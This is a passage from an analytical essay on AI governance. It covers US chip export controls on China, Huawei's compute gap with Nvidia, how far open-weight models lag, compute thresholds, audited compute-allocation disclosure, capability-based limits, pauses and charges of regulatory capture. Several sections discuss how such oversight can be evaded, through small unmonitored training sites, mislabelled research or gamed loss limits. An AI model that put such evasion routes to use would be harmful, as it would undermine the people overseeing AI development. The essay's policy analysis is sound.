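Other changes in 2026 made the rules stricter. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs the controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is based elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials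 dispute that there was ever a gap.

On 16 November the bureau announced a further rule. It is meant to make it harder for companies based in China and more than 20 other countries under US arms embargoes to train advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

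The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so it is too early to see its results. Earlier enforcement seems to have been patchy. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

### How far behind Chinese hardware is

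Even with these gaps, China has far less AI hardware than the US. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Nvidia was ahead before the controls began, so the controls can't explain its whole lead, but Somala and Bye think they restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding.

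Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye's central estimate of its capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Huawei's two main problems are a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and weaker chips. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give it about 99 times Huawei's total computing output. If Huawei also illegally imported ten times as much HBM as China could supply, it would have 11 times as much memory, but its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

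Huawei plans to eventually stack circuits vertically, which would fit more of them on a chip without finer patterns. Epoch AI expects the first Huawei AI chip of this kind in 2030. Other Chinese companies are making progress too. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) cites Iluvatar CoreX's report that its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures. But the H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a good chip adds little to China's total computing power until it can be made in large numbers.

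US export policy could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so that is about three million H100-equivalents. All the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, according to Cottier and Bye's figures.

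### The lag of open-weight models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only a few months behind the best closed models, which are American. China is far behind in computing power, so computing power can't be the only thing that determines how good a country's models are.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the first day a public closed model had reached its release-day score.

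| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 |

Access to chips isn't the only thing that determines how far behind a model is. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's model was 177 days behind, even though Amazon faced no export controls.

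The lag also depends on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of tests for all models, because each test suits the models of a particular period.

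All these figures compare models that the public can use. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer.

### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

The original delay formula assumes a complete freeze on compute, but China's computing power kept growing under the export controls. A freeze since October 2022 would have left China's developers about 1.8 years behind, if algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year and compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year.

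A fairer comparison assumes that China's compute grows as fast as everyone else's from a lower level. Suppose a developer has 1/k of the leader's compute and uses equally good methods. If compute grows c-fold a year and efficiency g-fold, its lag in years is:

Lag = ln k / (ln g + ln c)

With g at 6 and c at 4, Huawei's 25-fold disadvantage in chip output gives a lag of about 12 months, and the 14-fold difference between Horinger and Colossus 2 gives 10 months. If g is 3, the lags rise to 16 and 13 months. The measured lag of three to four and a half months would fit a disadvantage of only two- or threefold.

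One reason for the difference is that neither ratio measures the compute a Chinese developer can use. Huawei's output doesn't include Nvidia chips in China or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek, despite its progress with Chinese hardware, still produced most of its output on Western chips.

By August 2026, the Horinger site had used only about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed it. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the US, though those totals include data centres that don't run AI.

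Training a frontier model doesn't require the world's largest site either. If each H100-equivalent sustains 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. That is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. The work might take longer, since the estimate assumes Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

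Chinese developers have also learned to get more from limited compute, for example by serving many users in very large batches, according to SemiAnalysis. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to the spread of open-weight models that use compute efficiently. If Chinese developers improve their methods faster than their American rivals, their lag will be shorter than the formula predicts.

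Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can further shorten the time a follower needs to catch up. The follower can learn from the stronger model's answers without repeating the experiments and long training that its developer paid for. Export controls on chips don't stop this, because the follower needs only the text. Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. It is hard to say how much distillation has contributed to China's progress, because the developers who know have little reason to publish the answer.

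US chip export controls probably affect how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the US would keep a large lead in total compute. A country can train a strong model with a small part of its chips and still have too few to run millions of copies. If Huawei stays far behind Nvidia, that shortage could last for years, even though Chinese models are only months behind.

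### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier AI, uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

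Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate training compute before training a model, when nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. However, a fixed threshold covers less each year, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below 10²⁶ operations.

The table shows the resources needed for a 100-day training run that produces the same ability as 10²⁶ FLOP does today, if efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year. The figures use the chip speed assumed for Horinger and the electrical efficiency of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

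| Years from now | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 23 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 0.7 |

A 23-megawatt AI site is fairly easy to spot, but one that uses less than a megawatt could be in an ordinary office building. If efficiency rises only threefold a year, the training run would still need about 3,200 H100-equivalents after two years.

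This is a serious problem for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly. This is meant to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to use them, or may already be able to. Another LessWrong user replied that secret projects would be easier than assumed in the plan, so a pause couldn't last as long.

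Governments would have a lot of computing power to monitor. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of what was running. A treaty that covered only those companies would miss millions of H100-equivalents. Most of these serve ordinary purposes such as recommending videos, but 29,000 H100-equivalents is only about 0.15% of the total sold.

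Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that much depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that the latest methods could match Claude Fable 5 with 10²⁶ FLOP, but says matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He also guesses that a larger model, whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If only models of that size are dangerous, monitoring large clusters would still detect them.

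Nesov's reply is more convincing for the newest models than for any fixed level of ability. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 would take about 4 × 10²⁵ in 2029. If that ability is dangerous no matter who else has it, governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold and inspecting smaller sites. If the danger comes mainly from a model being ahead of everyone's defences, monitoring the largest clusters could remain useful for longer.

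Thresholds also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly, because outsiders are poor at estimating it, as Anthropic's disclosure showed.

### Limits on how companies divide their compute

A government could instead regulate what companies do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute and shift much of it away from making models more capable.

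1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it took and what code, data or model it used.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It also estimates how many chips were idle.
3. It publishes the division, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capabilities work.
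4. An outside auditor checks the results.

In one example, a company cuts its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. This limit would also cover the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms, which a threshold on single training runs would not. It would therefore slow the growth of training runs and, to the extent that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, slow that progress too. Customers could keep using existing models.

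A limit on the share of compute used for research still allows the amount to grow. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, 20% of it will exceed 66% of today's total after about ten months. To slow research for longer, the company would have to keep reducing the share or stop adding chips.

Capabilities work is also hard to define. A safety experiment may reveal a way to make models smarter, and a company may train its next model on conversations with customers. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. They note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for serving the public, which spreads both access to the models and knowledge of what they can do.

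Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their plan couldn't withstand a determined effort to cheat. A company might mislabel its research, for example, or do some of it on outside chips. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then, but nobody has yet shown this at a large company. Anthropic has begun to publish some information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how it allocates compute, and the company plans to have outside evaluators verify its figures.

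### Limits on measured capability

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on what models can do. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits, set by pretraining loss and other measures, and would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their AI had reached a certain milestone.

Better algorithms lower a model's loss even when compute stays the same, so a company couldn't avoid a limit on loss by training more efficiently. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute.

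Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool but thinks companies could easily game a limit based on it. Such a limit would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz adds that loss scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

Adding direct tests of ability would help, but it would give outsiders more to verify, which can be difficult. For example, Anthropic made redactions to METR's October assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether the findings depended on them, but readers still can't check the redacted material.

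### What a delay is worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a shorter and more specific delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law he outlines would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

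If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in 60 days and 2.2-fold in 90. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore hold back roughly one doubling at most, and less in practice because researchers could keep working with older models. That is little time to write a law or solve a basic problem in AI safety, but it could be enough to test a new model thoroughly and fix any problems found, before the model has influenced its successor.

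Amodei's wait ends after a set time, whatever anyone has learned by then. Pachocki's limits would hold until a company could monitor its models well enough, which ties the delay more closely to its purpose. But someone has to judge whether the company's monitoring is good enough, and the company has a strong interest in a favorable judgment.

A delay is also less useful if only some developers accept it. Ninety days is almost as long as the 93-day lead that the best closed models have over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The wait restricts only one use of a new model, so the leaders wouldn't lose all of that lead, but they could lose some of it, which is why they want their rivals to be bound by the same rules. Governments can make domestic companies wait together, but they would need an agreement with China to make Moonshot wait too.

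Even if everyone takes part, delay postpones the benefits of better models, such as new medicines. A year's delay may still be worthwhile if it prevents an irreversible disaster. If companies use the year only to prepare for faster growth afterwards, the public will have waited longer for those benefits and gained little.

### Idle chips and sudden jumps

A pause in training could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years while factories keep producing chips. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling each year, it would be nine times as large when the pause ended. If researchers also kept making algorithms six times as efficient each year, the effective compute available for a single training run could rise about 300-fold at once.

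Without the pause, developers might have gained as much over the same two years, but in several steps. Each new model would have given them and the public a chance to notice problems before the next one arrived. The actual size of the jump after the pause is uncertain, because companies need time to learn how to run much larger training jobs.

Limiting chip production would avoid building up this reserve, though it would also leave fewer chips to serve customers. Dean and Larsen's plan has companies report idle chips separately, which would reveal a growing stockpile. But a company wouldn't need idle chips to expand its research suddenly. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that abandoned the plan could raise its capabilities research from 20% to 66% of its compute by taking chips away from customers.

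### The incentive to build rival supply

Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to make its own chips. SemiAnalysis argues that Chinese leaders know they must secure a domestic supply, and Becher reports that these leaders have warned companies against buying American chips. If China succeeds, the US will lose chip sales to China and control over its supply.

China's chip programme began years before the AI boom, so the controls did not create this ambition. Ending them would not necessarily remove it either, because a government that has been cut off once may not trust its supplier again. The results so far favour the controls. Four years after they began, Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's AI chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

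China can retaliate by withholding supplies that the US needs. SemiAnalysis reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of vital materials. A government can therefore lose control over chips in a trade negotiation long before its rival learns to make them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that AI companies want limits for their own benefit. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

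The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can easily afford audits and lawyers, while a new competitor may not be able to. A common limit would also protect the leaders from being overtaken while they wait. Each company also has an interest in choosing what the limit measures. A limit on loss, for example, would restrict a company that relies on pretraining more than one that relies on reinforcement learning.

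But a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad, and the details matter more than who proposed it. A wait that applies only to the strongest models mainly burdens the companies that have them, while a licence that even the smallest developers need would protect those companies from competition.

The need for secrecy makes the charge harder to settle. Anthropic's redactions may help keep powerful methods from spreading, but a company might also make them to protect its lead. A regulator that saw the full evidence could judge whether the redactions were justified without revealing the company's methods to its rivals.
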